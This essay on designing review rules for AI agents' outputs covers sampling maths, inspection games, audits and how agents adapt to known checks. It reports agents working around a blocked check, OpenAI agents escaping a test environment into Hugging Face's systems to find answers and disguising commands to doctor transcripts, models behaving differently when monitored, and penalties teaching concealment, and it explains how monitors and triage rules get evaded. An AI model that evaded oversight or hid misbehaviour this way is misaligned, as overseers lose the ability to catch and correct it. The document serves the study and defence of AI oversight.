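Before reserving any reviews, the firm can use the auditors' discovery-sampling formula to work out how many random draws it needs. For rare misses and a 95% chance of finding one, the formula comes to

draws needed ≈ 3 × unflagged outputs ÷ (weekly misses worth detecting × reviewer detection rate)

If reviewers recognise half the misses they see, the firm needs 4,800 random reviews to detect 12 misses a week. That would take 120 weeks at 40 reviews a week, or 23 years at four a week. A firm that changes its agents' model every three months would replace each model before it had enough reviews to assess it.

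Forty random draws a week can still be enough to catch a large failure. If a new fault made 5% of unflagged outputs risky, the same reviewers would have a 64% chance of noticing at least one in the first week and an 87% chance within two. With four draws a week, the chance in the first week would be about 10%, so the firm would learn almost nothing from each week's random review.

One remedy is to pool results from many weeks, or from several teams that use the same agents and the same tree. The firm should record each output's chance of selection with its result, so that it can still weight the results correctly if the budget changes. Pooling across different models or rules produces an average that may describe none of them. The firm can also narrow the question to whether at least 1% of the 600 riskier unflagged outputs are dangerous. Reviewers who recognise half of the dangerous outputs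 they see need about 600 draws to answer this, or 30 weeks at 20 a week.

The other remedy is to test the tree on outputs that the firm already knows are risky. This takes no reviewer time, because software can run the tree on stored examples. If the tree flags 76 of 100 of them, its true rate for similar outputs is probably between 67% and 83%. The examples shouldn't come only from risky outputs that the tree has flagged before, since it would flag nearly all of them again.

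Planting cases with known errors in the review queue measures how often reviewers catch them. With five planted cases a week, reviewers would catch about one fewer real error every three weeks, and after a year the firm could estimate their detection rate to within about six percentage points. The planted cases need to look like real work, and some should appear among the random draws, where errors are rarer and so easier to miss. They must also be copies, so that approving one has no effect.

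According to a secondary account by LLMBase, OpenAI's monitor sent about 1,000 conversations with moderate-severity alerts to human reviewers, and many came from exercises in which staff deliberately tried to provoke bad behaviour. The monitor rated no conversation at the highest severity level. That is reassuring only if it would recognise behaviour that severe, which OpenAI could test by planting examples.

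Planted cases can't reveal dangers the firm hasn't thought of. Even with only 20 reviews a week, it makes sense to use one or two on randomly chosen outputs and keep the results.

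## What happens when an agent's behaviour adapts to a known rule?

The figures for the invented firm assume that its agents produce the same mix of outputs whatever the firm reviews. But a flag stops a task, makes a developer wait, or lowers the agent's score in training. Behaviour that avoids flags therefore tends to spread, and some of it will be as risky as the behaviour it replaces. Tests on recordings of past behaviour can't show this effect. Zhang and colleagues, for example, did not test agents that knew about their rules.

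### Adapting without trying to hide

Agents can gradually produce fewer outputs that a rule flags, even if neither they nor their users are trying to avoid review. One cause is training, which rewards some outputs more than others. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company subtracts 0.2 from the reward whenever its triage rule flags an output, and an agent has three ways to finish a task.

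| Way of finishing the task | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Risky, and the rule flags it | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Risky, and the rule passes it | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The penalty shifts training from the risky method that the rule flags to the risky method that it doesn't flag. Training would have favoured the safe method only if the unflagged risky one had received a reward below 0.90. So the penalty's effect depends on how much reward the agent's unflagged alternatives receive, and the reward doesn't measure whether they are safe.

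A firm can create the same pressure by accident if it trains its next agent on examples of past work and leaves out everything the tree flagged. This removes the flagged mistakes but keeps the ones the tree missed. Similarly, *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists pressure from a monitor among the reasons a model's written reasoning may stop being useful for oversight.

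An agent can also adapt within a single session. When a check blocks an action, the agent learns that the action will not pass, and in auto mode it also learns why. This is often useful. In OpenAI's example of 10,000 actions, Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals.

But an agent that keeps trying may also find something that the check doesn't recognise. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept going. In one case, it worked around a check that had blocked its first attempt. It was open about this in both its comments to the user and its reasoning, and it seems to have been trying to finish its task, not to deceive anyone.

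OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that follows whole sessions, because a sequence of steps can have an unacceptable result even when each step looks acceptable. OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity.

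People's choices can have the same effect as training. A developer who tries two prompts will probably keep the one that causes fewer interruptions, and colleagues may copy it. That prompt may cause fewer flags because the agent works more safely, or because the agent's mistakes now happen in places the rule doesn't cover. The developer has no easy way to tell which, and a manager who praises teams for low flag counts gives them little reason to find out. Many Claude Code users have turned off permission checks, which shows that people avoid interruptions, but not that they choose prompts for this reason.

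### Half the catches, nearly as many flags

At the invented firm, the tree flags 400 outputs a week, 38 of them risky. Suppose half of the risky outputs at each of the two "review" exits move to the groups that the tree passes, and do as much harm as before.

The tree now flags 381 outputs. Reviewers read all 110 remaining irreversible actions, 10 of which are risky. They have 90 reviews left for the 271 outputs at the other "review" exit, where they can expect to see about 3 of the 9 risky ones. In total they see about 13 risky outputs instead of 25, so recall at budget falls from about 50% to about 26%.

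The agents still produce 50 risky outputs a week, but the tree now passes 31 of them without review instead of 12. The firm could mistake this change for an improvement, because its records show 5% fewer flags and reviewers are finding about half as many problems.

The damage depends heavily on which risky outputs move, as the next table shows.

| Risky outputs that move to unflagged groups | Outputs flagged | Risky outputs reviewed | Recall at budget |
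|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 25 | 50% |
| All 18 at the second "review" exit | 382 | 20 | 40% |
| Half of those at each "review" exit | 381 | 13 | 26% |
| All 20 irreversible ones | 380 | 6 | 13% |

The last three rows have almost the same number of flags, so a firm that tracks only this number could not tell a modest loss from a severe one. Irreversible actions matter most because reviewers read all of them but only some of the other actions.

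Random reviews would reveal the shift, but slowly. Suppose the firm spends 40 reviews a week on unflagged outputs and its reviewers miss nothing. Once half of the risky outputs that used to be flagged go unflagged, those reviews would find about seven risky outputs a year, up from two or three. In the first three months they would find fewer than two on average, which the firm could easily attribute to chance.

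### People who know where the line is

Banks in the United States must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. Some customers split their deposits to stay below that amount. Doing this to avoid a report has been a crime since 1986, even if the money is legal. Some of these customers have something to hide and others just dislike attention, but in both cases they deposit the same total and the government receives fewer reports.

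Economists have measured a similar response among Spanish companies. Spain's tax authority has a special unit for companies with more than €6 million in annual revenue, and the unit has more auditors per taxpayer than the rest of the authority. Companies on either side of the line face the same tax rates and procedures, so the main change at €6 million is closer monitoring. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, studied company accounts from 1995 to 2007 and found that a significant number of firms reported revenue just below the line.

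On average, firms lowered their reported revenue by about €94,000, or 1.6%. Many firms did not respond, and the researchers estimated that those that did lowered theirs by an average of between €276,000 and €520,000. The later published version (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) reports the same bunching below the revenue threshold.

At least some firms below the €6 million revenue line appear to have misreported their accounts, for example by hiding revenue or exaggerating what they spent on materials. If firms had stayed below the line only by selling less, spending on materials and on wages, each as a share of revenue, should both have been higher just above the line than just below it. The wage share was higher, but the materials share was sharply lower.

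Bunching was also stronger among manufacturers and wholesalers than among shops and restaurants. Sales between businesses leave more of a paper trail, so extra auditors are more likely to catch a manufacturer that cheats. Firms apparently tried hardest to avoid monitoring where it would have worked best. If agents' behaviour follows the same pattern, the most effective cues for choosing what to review may lose their value fastest. However, the tax evaders knew about the threshold, and an agent in training may not know about the rule at all.

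Misreporting can also move to a different part of the accounts. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez cite a study from Ecuador in which the authorities got better at checking firms' revenue, and firms began misreporting their costs instead. In a study of small American businesses, the businesses claimed higher expenses after card companies began reporting their sales to the tax authority, and their taxable income barely changed. This resembles the firm's example, where the cue improves and the harm stays the same.

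Spanish companies above the €6 million line, which were monitored more closely, reported taxable profits of about 6% of revenue, compared with 5% for those below. This gap extended well beyond the firms near the line, so bunching just below it can't alone explain the difference. The researchers conclude that monitoring made larger firms more honest, and that Spain would gain from extending it to smaller ones. A rule can therefore be worth having even if some firms adapt to it.

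In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The regulators had measured the harm itself, but only under conditions that the software could recognise. AI models also sometimes perform differently depending on whether they are being monitored, according to 凤凰网's report on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

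### Strategic classification

Computer scientists have turned this problem into a game between someone who makes a rule and someone who responds to it. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, call the players Jury and Contestant. They move in a fixed order:

1. Jury publishes a rule that accepts some cases and rejects others.
2. Contestant, who knows the rule, receives a case and may change it, at a cost that both players know.
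3. The rule decides on the changed case.

Contestant wants to be accepted without paying too much. Jury wants the decision to be right for the case as it was before the change. In symbols, Jury tries to maximise

share of correct decisions = Pr[h(x) = f(Δ(x))]

where x is the original case, Δ(x) is what Contestant turns it into, f is Jury's rule and h is the correct answer. Acceptance scores 1 and rejection scores −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance is worth 2, and Contestant makes the change only if it costs less than that.

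In Hardt and colleagues' opening example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school admits children based on the number of books in their homes, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a place is worth $1,000 to a family, a book costs $10, and the children who deserve a place are those whose homes had at least 200 books before anyone knew about the rule.

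If the school admits everyone with 200 books, any family with at least 101 will buy the rest, and many undeserving children will get in. A school that expects this can set the cut-off at 299. A family with 200 books will then spend $990 on 99 more. A family with 199 would have to spend $1,000, as much as the place is worth, so it doesn't buy them. The school makes the right decisions again, but deserving families with fewer than 299 books have to buy books they don't want.

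The researchers also applied their method to spam reviews on a Brazilian social network. Some features of spam are hard to change. For example, a spammer who removes the link from a message loses the reason for sending it. By accounting for how hard each feature is to change, the method did better than a standard support vector machine, even with a small amount of gaming and even when the assumptions about difficulty were somewhat wrong. The spammers' responses were simulated, so the result does not show how real spammers would have reacted.

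The invented firm should consider how easily an agent could change each cue without reducing the harm. The 280 outputs at the second "review" exit reach outside the project folder and have a target the user did not name, and changing either of these danger signs would let an output pass. An irreversible action can avoid a flag only if the answer to the first question changes, so the firm should take the most care over how it measures irreversibility.

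Finding the best rule is very hard in general. Hardt and colleagues proved that, under some assumptions about how hard it is for an agent to change its behaviour, no efficient method can even get close to the best rule unless a widely held belief in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to finding a rule that is merely better than all its near neighbours. These results matter little to a firm with three yes-or-no cues, which could try all 256 possible rules. Its main problem is that it doesn't know how hard each change in behaviour is for the agent. That depends on how the agent was trained and what other ways it has to finish each task, and it may change with the next model.

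Keeping the rule secret offers limited protection. Hardt and colleagues point out that a secret rule may leak, and that outsiders can often work it out from its decisions. There is little to work out in the firm's tree, which gives one verdict for each of only eight combinations of danger signs.

### When avoiding the cue is what the firm wanted

In the school example, buying books does nothing for the child. In the game, no change by Contestant counts as an improvement, because decisions are judged by the original case. But some changes do make a case better, and the school might be delighted if parents responded to the rule by reading with their children.

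Whether a response is gaming or improvement depends on how the cue relates to the harm. A permanent deletion is dangerous because nobody can undo it. If an agent starts backing up data before deleting it, it avoids the firm's first question and also removes most of the danger. The other two cues are less closely tied to harm, so more of the responses to them could be gaming.

| Danger sign | A change that reduces harm | A change that affects only the cue |
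|---|---|---|
| The action is irreversible | The agent makes a backup that works | A backup exists, but nobody could restore the data from it |
| It reaches outside the project folder | The agent leaves other teams' files alone | The agent does equal damage inside the folder |
| The user did not name the target | The agent asks the user first | Users paste a list of every possible target into each prompt |

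Suppose the tree now treats ten of the firm's 20 risky irreversible actions as reversible because they have backups, and so passes them. If the backups work, those ten actions are no longer risky. But the review queue can look the same even if the backups are useless.

| | Outputs flagged | Risky outputs reviewed | Risky outputs not reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 400 | 25 | 25 |
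| The backups work | 390 | 16 | 24 |
| The backups are useless | 390 | 16 | 34 |

Recall at budget is misleading here too. When the backups work, it falls from 50% to 39%, because reviewers always saw the risky outputs that disappeared. Yet the firm is better off, with ten fewer risky outputs a week and slightly fewer that escape review. To find out whether the backups work, the firm has to try restoring the data from some of the newly reversible actions.

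Volkswagen's cars show why this distinction shouldn't be relied on too much. Pollution was the harm regulators cared about, yet the company found a way to score well on tests without reducing it on the road. A cue that describes the harm itself is hard to game only if the firm using the agent measures that harm in real work and doesn't rely on the agent's own report.

Genuine improvement can also go too far. Of the firm's 120 irreversible actions, 100 are safe, and many are presumably deletions that a user asked for. An agent that learned to avoid all irreversible actions would leave jobs unfinished and keep data that the firm meant to destroy.

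### Models that avoid review on purpose

A model could also have aims that its developers don't want and act so as to hide them. This would be worse than ordinary drift, in which training only favours whatever happened to escape the rule in the past. A model with a hidden aim could respond to a new rule as soon as it learned about it, and could evade review only for the actions that matter most.

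Developers and outside evaluators mostly think that serious harm of this kind is unlikely for now, with varying confidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and very unlikely to have a severe and general misalignment that nobody has noticed. If they did have such a misalignment, the report considers the resulting catastrophic harm only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

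Much of the case for a low rating rests on not having seen such behaviour, which is good evidence only if someone would have noticed it had it occurred. Anthropic acknowledges, among the limits of its assessment, that models may be better at acting covertly and may recognise tests more often than it believes.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. But they attributed this mostly to the limits of the models' capabilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and they did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment. If they are right, the low-risk conclusion could stop holding as models improve. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's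 internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but it made no redactions and their conclusions did not change.

Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, also for METR, writes that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. In recent real incidents where agents pursued goals their supervisors would have rejected, the agents left plenty of evidence in their logs and written reasoning. In one OpenAI case that Rein links to, a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But these are all incidents that somebody noticed, so they can't show how many went unnoticed.

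Others doubt that anyone can yet measure the risk reliably. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment test results, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

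For a firm choosing a triage rule today, ordinary adaptation is probably a more immediate problem than deliberate evasion. A penalty, a refusal or an impatient user is enough to cause it, and OpenAI has already seen an agent work around a check while openly explaining what it was doing. A firm that reads its logs can catch an agent like that. If a model set out to avoid review, the firm might not be able to trust the logs, which is why Rein wants companies to protect the systems that record agents' work as carefully as any other part of their security.

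## What keeps a review rule useful once it is known?

People and models both adapt to a rule they encounter often, so a known triage rule keeps working only if avoiding it isn't worth the trouble. Economists study this as the inspection game, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides how often to inspect.

### How often must someone look?

Suppose a risky act gains the agent g if nobody notices it and costs the agent L if a reviewer does. Let q be the chance that a person reviews the output, and d the reviewer detection rate. On average, the act is worth

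(1 − q × d) × g − q × d × L

It doesn't pay if

q × d ≥ g / (g + L)

Reviewers have to catch half of all risky acts when the loss equals the gain, but only a tenth when the loss is nine times the gain.

The invented firm falls far short of this for most of its outputs. If each week it reviews 40 outputs drawn at random from the 9,600 that its tree passes, each has a 1 in 240 chance of review. Even if reviewers miss nothing, this deters a risky act only if L is at least 239 times g. The table gives the smallest loss that would deter the act, as a multiple of g.

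| Group | Chance of review | Reviewers miss nothing | Reviewers recognise half | Reviewers recognise 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6.4 |
| Other flagged outputs | 1 in 7 | 6 | 13 | about 50 |
| Unflagged outputs | 1 in 240 | 239 | 479 | about 1,760 |

Repeating the risky act until reviewers catch it doesn't change the calculation. On average, 239 acts would go unnoticed before the first catch, so the loss from being caught would still have to outweigh 239 gains. A loss that large is conceivable if one catch leads the firm to correct the habit in all its agents at once.

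*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar case, a yearly audit of a company's 20 data controls. An auditor who checks 8 of them and recognises 80% of the faults in them has a 32% chance of finding a given fault in one year and a 69% chance over three. The book recommends recognising more faults and choosing better controls to check, rather than hiring more auditors.

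### The inspector's temptation

A manager who sees a clean year of random reviews will want to cut them. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model this with an AI model that solves tasks and an auditor that chooses when to check. If neither side binds itself in advance, and the punishment is large enough to matter, the game has one equilibrium, where neither gains by changing its behaviour alone:

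share of safe outputs = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) ÷ (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

This formula does not include the solver's punishment. If the auditor gains 10 from a catch, loses 1 on each audit and loses nothing on a false alarm, a tenth of the outputs will be risky no matter how heavy the punishment is. A heavier punishment only lets the auditor check less often. The firm can avoid this result by fixing the number of random reviews in advance and not cutting it just because the reviews find nothing.

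### Does a model respond to penalties?

Agarwal and colleagues say that a model has an incentive towards a behaviour only if its training makes that behaviour more likely. On this reading, a model's g is the extra reward a risky act gets in training when nobody flags it, compared with doing the task safely, and L is the loss in reward when somebody does. After training, a review can still stop harm, but it deters risky acts only if the firm uses the results to train the next model or the model itself reasons about getting caught. The developers who write an agent's prompts, however, can respond to penalties at any time.

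Models that expect a check don't necessarily behave better. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) recounts that the agents wrongly believed the scorer would audit their transcripts and discussed ways to doctor the record. They disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined.

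Penalties in training change behaviour, but rare ones work badly. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models to get high scores from an automatic scorer with known blind spots. In some runs, a better scorer audited a random share of the answers and penalised those whose original score was much too high. They kept the audit rate times the penalty constant, so rarer audits carried larger penalties. In the simplest theory, these combinations should all deter equally well.

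Rare, large fines worked less well than frequent, smaller ones with the same expected fine per answer. With audits of 2% of answers and a fine of 50, AI judges preferred the trained model to the starting model 67.2% of the time, compared with 66.6% without audits. With audits of 20% and a fine of 5, they preferred it 71.4% of the time. The researchers think that rare, huge fines make training erratic because a few fined answers dominate each update. These effects are small and come from small models, but they suggest that a firm with a review rate of 1 in 240 can't make up for it by setting L at 239 times g. That rate is only about a fifth of the lowest rate in the experiment.

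### When a penalty teaches concealment

Hochberg uses a mathematical model to work out when a penalty stops cheating and when it only leads the agent to hide the cheating. In an example with invented numbers, an agent faces a task that it can't complete honestly. Cheating earns a reward of 1 and takes effort worth 0.05, and hiding it takes another 0.1. A monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of hidden cheating. The penalty withholds the reward whenever the monitor catches the agent.

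| What the agent does | Worth without the penalty | Worth with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats openly | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Cheats and hides it | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Gives up | 0 | 0 |

The penalty gives the agent most reason to hide its cheating, and the monitor then raises two thirds fewer flags although the agent cheats as often as before. In general, an agent does better by hiding its cheating than by cheating openly whenever hiding loses less reward than it saves.

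Adding a fine increases the advantage of hiding over open cheating. If the fine is large enough, giving up becomes the best choice, but the size needed depends on how often the monitor flags honest agents. In this example, the fine must exceed about 1.8 times the reward if the monitor never flags honest agents, and 11 times if it flags them 25% of the time. If it flags them as often as it catches hidden cheating, no fine is enough. In one of Hochberg's own examples, the fine must exceed 8.7 times the reward.

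Penalties work better on tasks that the agent expects to be able to do honestly. In another of Hochberg's examples, hiding benefits the agent only if it thinks the chance that the task is impossible is above 8%. The July incident fits this pattern. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their shared message board. So one easy cue for the firm to check might be whether any earlier run has completed the same task, though nobody seems to have tested this for triage.

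### The best way to spread audits

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) ask in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* how an agency should allocate its audits when everyone knows the audit rates. Their agents are people or firms that report private information, such as applicants for an American benefit limited to people with less than $2,000 in countable assets.

Each possible report k brings a payment, pay(k). The agency audits a share p(k) of the people who make that report, and anyone who made it falsely pays a penalty, pen(k), at least as large as the payment. A false report is therefore worth

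pay(k) − p(k) × pen(k)

The agency announces its rates, people respond, and if several responses are stable, the agency plans for the worst one.

Everyone who gains by lying picks whichever false report is worth most. It is therefore wasteful to audit one tempting report heavily while another remains more profitable. The agency can instead choose a level u and audit each tempting report just enough that a lie is worth no more than u:

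p(k) = (pay(k) − u) ÷ pen(k)

Reports that pay less than u need no audits at all.

Das and colleagues prove that if each audit has a cost but the number of audits is unlimited, a fast method can find audit rates as close to optimal as the agency likes, though exactly optimal rates may not exist. In one of their examples, honest claimants receive either 1 or 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming 2 is 4. If the agency audits more than a quarter of the higher claims, everyone is honest. At exactly a quarter, lying pays as much as honesty, so in the worst case everyone lies. For any rate above a quarter, a rate slightly closer to a quarter also keeps everyone honest and costs less.

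This is the inspection game again, where a successful liar gains g = 1 and a liar whom the agency catches ends up L = 3 worse off than an honest person. Lying is therefore worse than honesty on average when the chance of being caught is above g/(g + L), which is a quarter. A firm that estimates this threshold for its own reviews should keep the chance of catching a lie well above it, because its estimates of g and L will be rough.

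With a fixed budget, Das and colleagues find a point below which audits no longer keep people honest. If the agency can afford no more than

number of people × (highest payment − next highest) ÷ penalty for falsely claiming the highest

audits, then everyone claiming the highest payment is stable, however the agency divides its budget. In the example, that happens with one audit or fewer for every four people. Liars protect one another, because each extra false claim lowers the chance that the agency checks any particular one. Above this point, the researchers give a fast method for finding the best policy.

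The most attractive "claim" for the firm's agents is whatever makes the tree pass an output. If L were nine times g, the firm would need 960 random reviews a week to deter risky acts among its 9,600 unflagged outputs, but it has only 40.

Das and colleagues prove that when audits are costly, an agency does no better by setting audit rates after seeing the reports than by fixing them in advance, as long as the penalty grows no faster than the payment in percentage terms. A penalty of three times the payment plus a fixed fee meets this condition. People respond to the rates they face, so some fixed set of rates can produce any behaviour that a policy of reacting to reports can.

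The theorem assumes that the agency knows everyone's payoffs and that an audit always reveals the truth. The researchers leave imperfect audits for future work. The firm knows less than the theorem requires, and if it can only guess at g and L, it has good reason to react to what it sees.

The assumption about perfect audits also explains a disagreement over penalties. Das and colleagues find that a higher penalty never hurts the agency, but in Hochberg's model it can push agents to conceal more. Reviewers of agents' work miss a lot, and probably more when an agent has hidden something, so Hochberg's assumptions are closer to the firm's situation.

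### Unpredictable audits and announced ones

Financial auditors have to be partly unpredictable. The IAASB's revised fraud standard requires them to vary the nature, timing and extent of their work in ways the company can't foresee, and the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 13* (now AS 2301) has a similar requirement. The PCAOB also applies this idea when it inspects auditors. According to its *Basics of Inspections*, it selects most audits by risk and the rest at random, and the audit firms can't influence the choice.

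Varying how people review outputs may matter as much as varying which outputs they review. If reviewers only read the finished code, an agent's risky habits can persist in the rest of its work. The firm could occasionally restore a backup, compare an agent's log with the database's record, or ask someone from another team to do the review.

The best field evidence on audits that people know about comes from *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007), which studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. After receiving the funds but before starting work, some villages learned that government auditors would certainly examine their project. The others faced the usual chance of about 4%. To measure theft, engineers later dug samples from each road, estimated its actual cost, and compared this with the village's reported spending.

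*Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, reports that the missing share of spending fell from 27.7% to 19.2% when villages knew they were certain to be audited. Announced audits can therefore deter corruption, but nearly a fifth of the money still went missing in those villages.

Olken suggests that the auditors' findings may explain why. Most of them were about procedure, such as poor paperwork, and would not have proved theft. In the inspection game's terms, the experiment raised q to 1 but left d low. Some of the corruption also seems to have changed form, with project officials giving more of the jobs to their relatives when they expected an audit.

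*Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) reports another side effect in the same experiment: encouraging villagers to monitor the projects reduced missing spending only where there was no government audit. Developers may similarly stop watching their agents if they think a review team will do it.

Olken compared a certain audit with an unlikely one, so the experiment can't tell us whether surprise audits deter more than announced ones.

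### Cues that are hard to fake

The firm can start by taking cues from records that the agent doesn't write, because the agent can't change those records by, for example, describing a public site as private. After outside testers found gaps in auto mode, Anthropic strengthened it mainly by giving the checker more facts about the agent's surroundings. The checker now receives information on whether a destination is public or private before the agent sends code there, and on whether there are unsaved changes before the agent runs a command that could discard them.

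System records also held up in the July incident, in which OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed had reached the logs its graders and monitors use. This protection lasts only while agents can't write to those logs, and agents that can break into another company might also be able to gain write access. Recording more facts also costs money and may expose private data to more people.

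A true record doesn't help if the agent can change the fact without reducing the harm, as with a useless backup. So the firm should prefer cues that are expensive to avoid. The value of avoiding one is

fall in the chance that reviewers catch the act × (g + L)

An agent that makes an irreversible action look reversible lowers its chance of review from certain to 1 in 240. An agent that avoids a flag at the tree's last question lowers it only from 1 in 7 to 1 in 240. If reviewers miss nothing, the first change is worth about seven times as much to the agent as the second, so the firm should spend most on testing whether "reversible" actions really are. Under the same formula, a bigger penalty can backfire because it raises the value of every way around the rule.

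Few cues are both easy to check and hard to avoid. A firm that uses only such cues may have none that catch slow leaks or subtle faults in code.

### Keeping flags out of training

If flags never affect a model's rewards, training does not directly favour outputs that avoid them. Hochberg reports that OpenAI follows this policy with its misalignment monitors, keeping flagged samples in the training data with their rewards unchanged. As a result, the model may continue to earn rewards for the behaviour the monitor caught. The policy also does not stop users from choosing prompts that trigger fewer flags.

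It may be better to remove the reason for the risky act. If g is zero or less, no reviews are needed in the inspection game. In Hochberg's model, repairing the flaw that rewards cheating never favours concealment, whether or not the monitor would have caught the cheating. The firm could, for example, remove write access to a live database that agents were using as a shortcut. But developers can repair only the flaws they know about, and those are the ones their monitors can detect.

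Firms can also reward an agent for admitting that it can't finish a task. After the July incident, OpenAI began expanding its graders to reward models that correctly identify a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely. In Hochberg's model, this works if an honest report is rewarded more than hidden cheating. The firm then has to check some of the reports, or agents will learn to report hard tasks as impossible.

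### Secret rules and secret draws

A secret rule is harder for people to plan around, and a rule that changes every month gives them less time to learn it. Secrecy is less effective against training, because a model can learn to avoid what a rule penalises without anyone describing the rule. But developers can't fix an agent's habit if nobody may tell them why the firm keeps flagging it, and a firm that frequently changes its cues can't easily compare one month's results with the next. A firm that rotates cues should record which version applied to each output.

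The firm can publish its rule and still keep the random draw secret. An agent that knows which outputs people will read can behave well only in those. *Blindfold* (2026) describes systems in which agents could find this out without penalty before committing to an action, and the audit's guarantee failed when an agent knew what to look for. The firm should make the draw only once the output is final, or hide it from the agent. A delay in processing, for example, could reveal that an output was selected. Hiding the draw is harder for permission prompts, because the agent has to stop and wait.

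A random-number generator, not an AI model, should make the random draw of outputs for review. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) reports that models without a randomising tool usually chose the more likely option, even when their instructions gave exact probabilities. When they could see their past choices, they alternated, filled quotas or stuck with one option. With the tool, every model followed the probabilities closely.

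A review rule may also stay useful if the AI can't tell tests from real tasks. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* makes a theoretical case that such an AI may behave better in both, or reveal bad aims during a test. This gives the firm another reason to make planted cases look like ordinary work.

### A random floor for every group

Reserving some random reviews for every group means no agent or developer can be sure that a category of output will escape review. But as the table above shows, 40 reviews are too few to deter much.

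Giving half of them to the 600 unflagged outputs outside the project folder helps a little. The loss needed falls from 239 to 29 times the gain for those 600, but rises to 449 times the gain for the other 9,000.

Random review creates a steadier workload than targeted review. Wang and colleagues set a threshold to audit the 5% of answers on which two automatic scorers disagreed most. As training changed the model, the same threshold selected 8.2%. Per audit, random and targeted selection improved the model about equally. That probably wouldn't hold at the firm, where an output the tree sends to review is far more likely to be risky than a random one.

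### Testing on cases the designers never saw

If a team revises a rule after seeing its failures, the new rule will usually do well on those same failures. Apollo Research's retest of auto mode avoided this problem by including attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on attacks that included those Anthropic used for its repairs, so the results on the unseen set are the better guide. If the old checker had missed 12 of 100 unseen attacks, the repaired one would miss 6 of those 12 and about 2 of the other 88, or about 8 in all, at the rates Apollo measured on that set. The improvement therefore seems to have carried over to new attacks.

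Even so, the unseen attacks did not change in response to the repaired checker. A harder test would let the attacker study the new rule and try again. Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar test of their own system, using attackers who know about the monitor and avoid obvious cues. Such tests take skilled people, and if the designers tune the rule after seeing the results, they need a new set of cases to test it again.

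### How gaming shows

When a rule has a numerical threshold, gaming can produce an excess of outputs just below it. Suppose the firm flags any action that touches more than 1,000 customer records. If the number of actions that touch 900 to 1,000 records doubles while the number just above 1,000 drops, agents or developers are probably splitting large jobs. Economists test for this by fitting a smooth curve to the counts away from the threshold, extending it to the threshold, and comparing it with the actual counts there.

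Wang and colleagues used this test on their audited models. Under targeted audits, they found 3.7% more answers just below the threshold than the curve predicted, compared with 0.1% under random audits, which had no threshold to avoid. The difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that models' answers may begin to cluster just below a threshold even if no one tells the models where it is.

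A tree with yes-or-no questions has no such line, so the firm should monitor the actions that leave at each exit instead. In the earlier case, ten of the 20 risky irreversible actions a week start to pass as reversible. The number of actions leaving at the first exit falls from 120 to 110, which is within normal weekly variation. The risky share of those actions falls from 16.7% to 9.1%, which is a much clearer signal if reviewers are catching most of the risky ones.

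A falling share of risky outputs could also mean that the agents have become safer. The firm needs other evidence to tell the difference.

| Evidence | If agents became safer | If the harm moved elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Risky outputs found at the "review" exits | Fewer | Fewer |
| Risky outputs found by random review of what the tree passes | No more than before | More |
| Flags from a separate check that played no part in training or selection | Fewer | About as many |

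Random review is the most direct way to find out, but it is slow. The firm can speed it up by checking where the missing outputs probably went. For example, if fewer actions are being classed as irreversible, it can draw a week's random reviews from deletions that are now classed as reversible.

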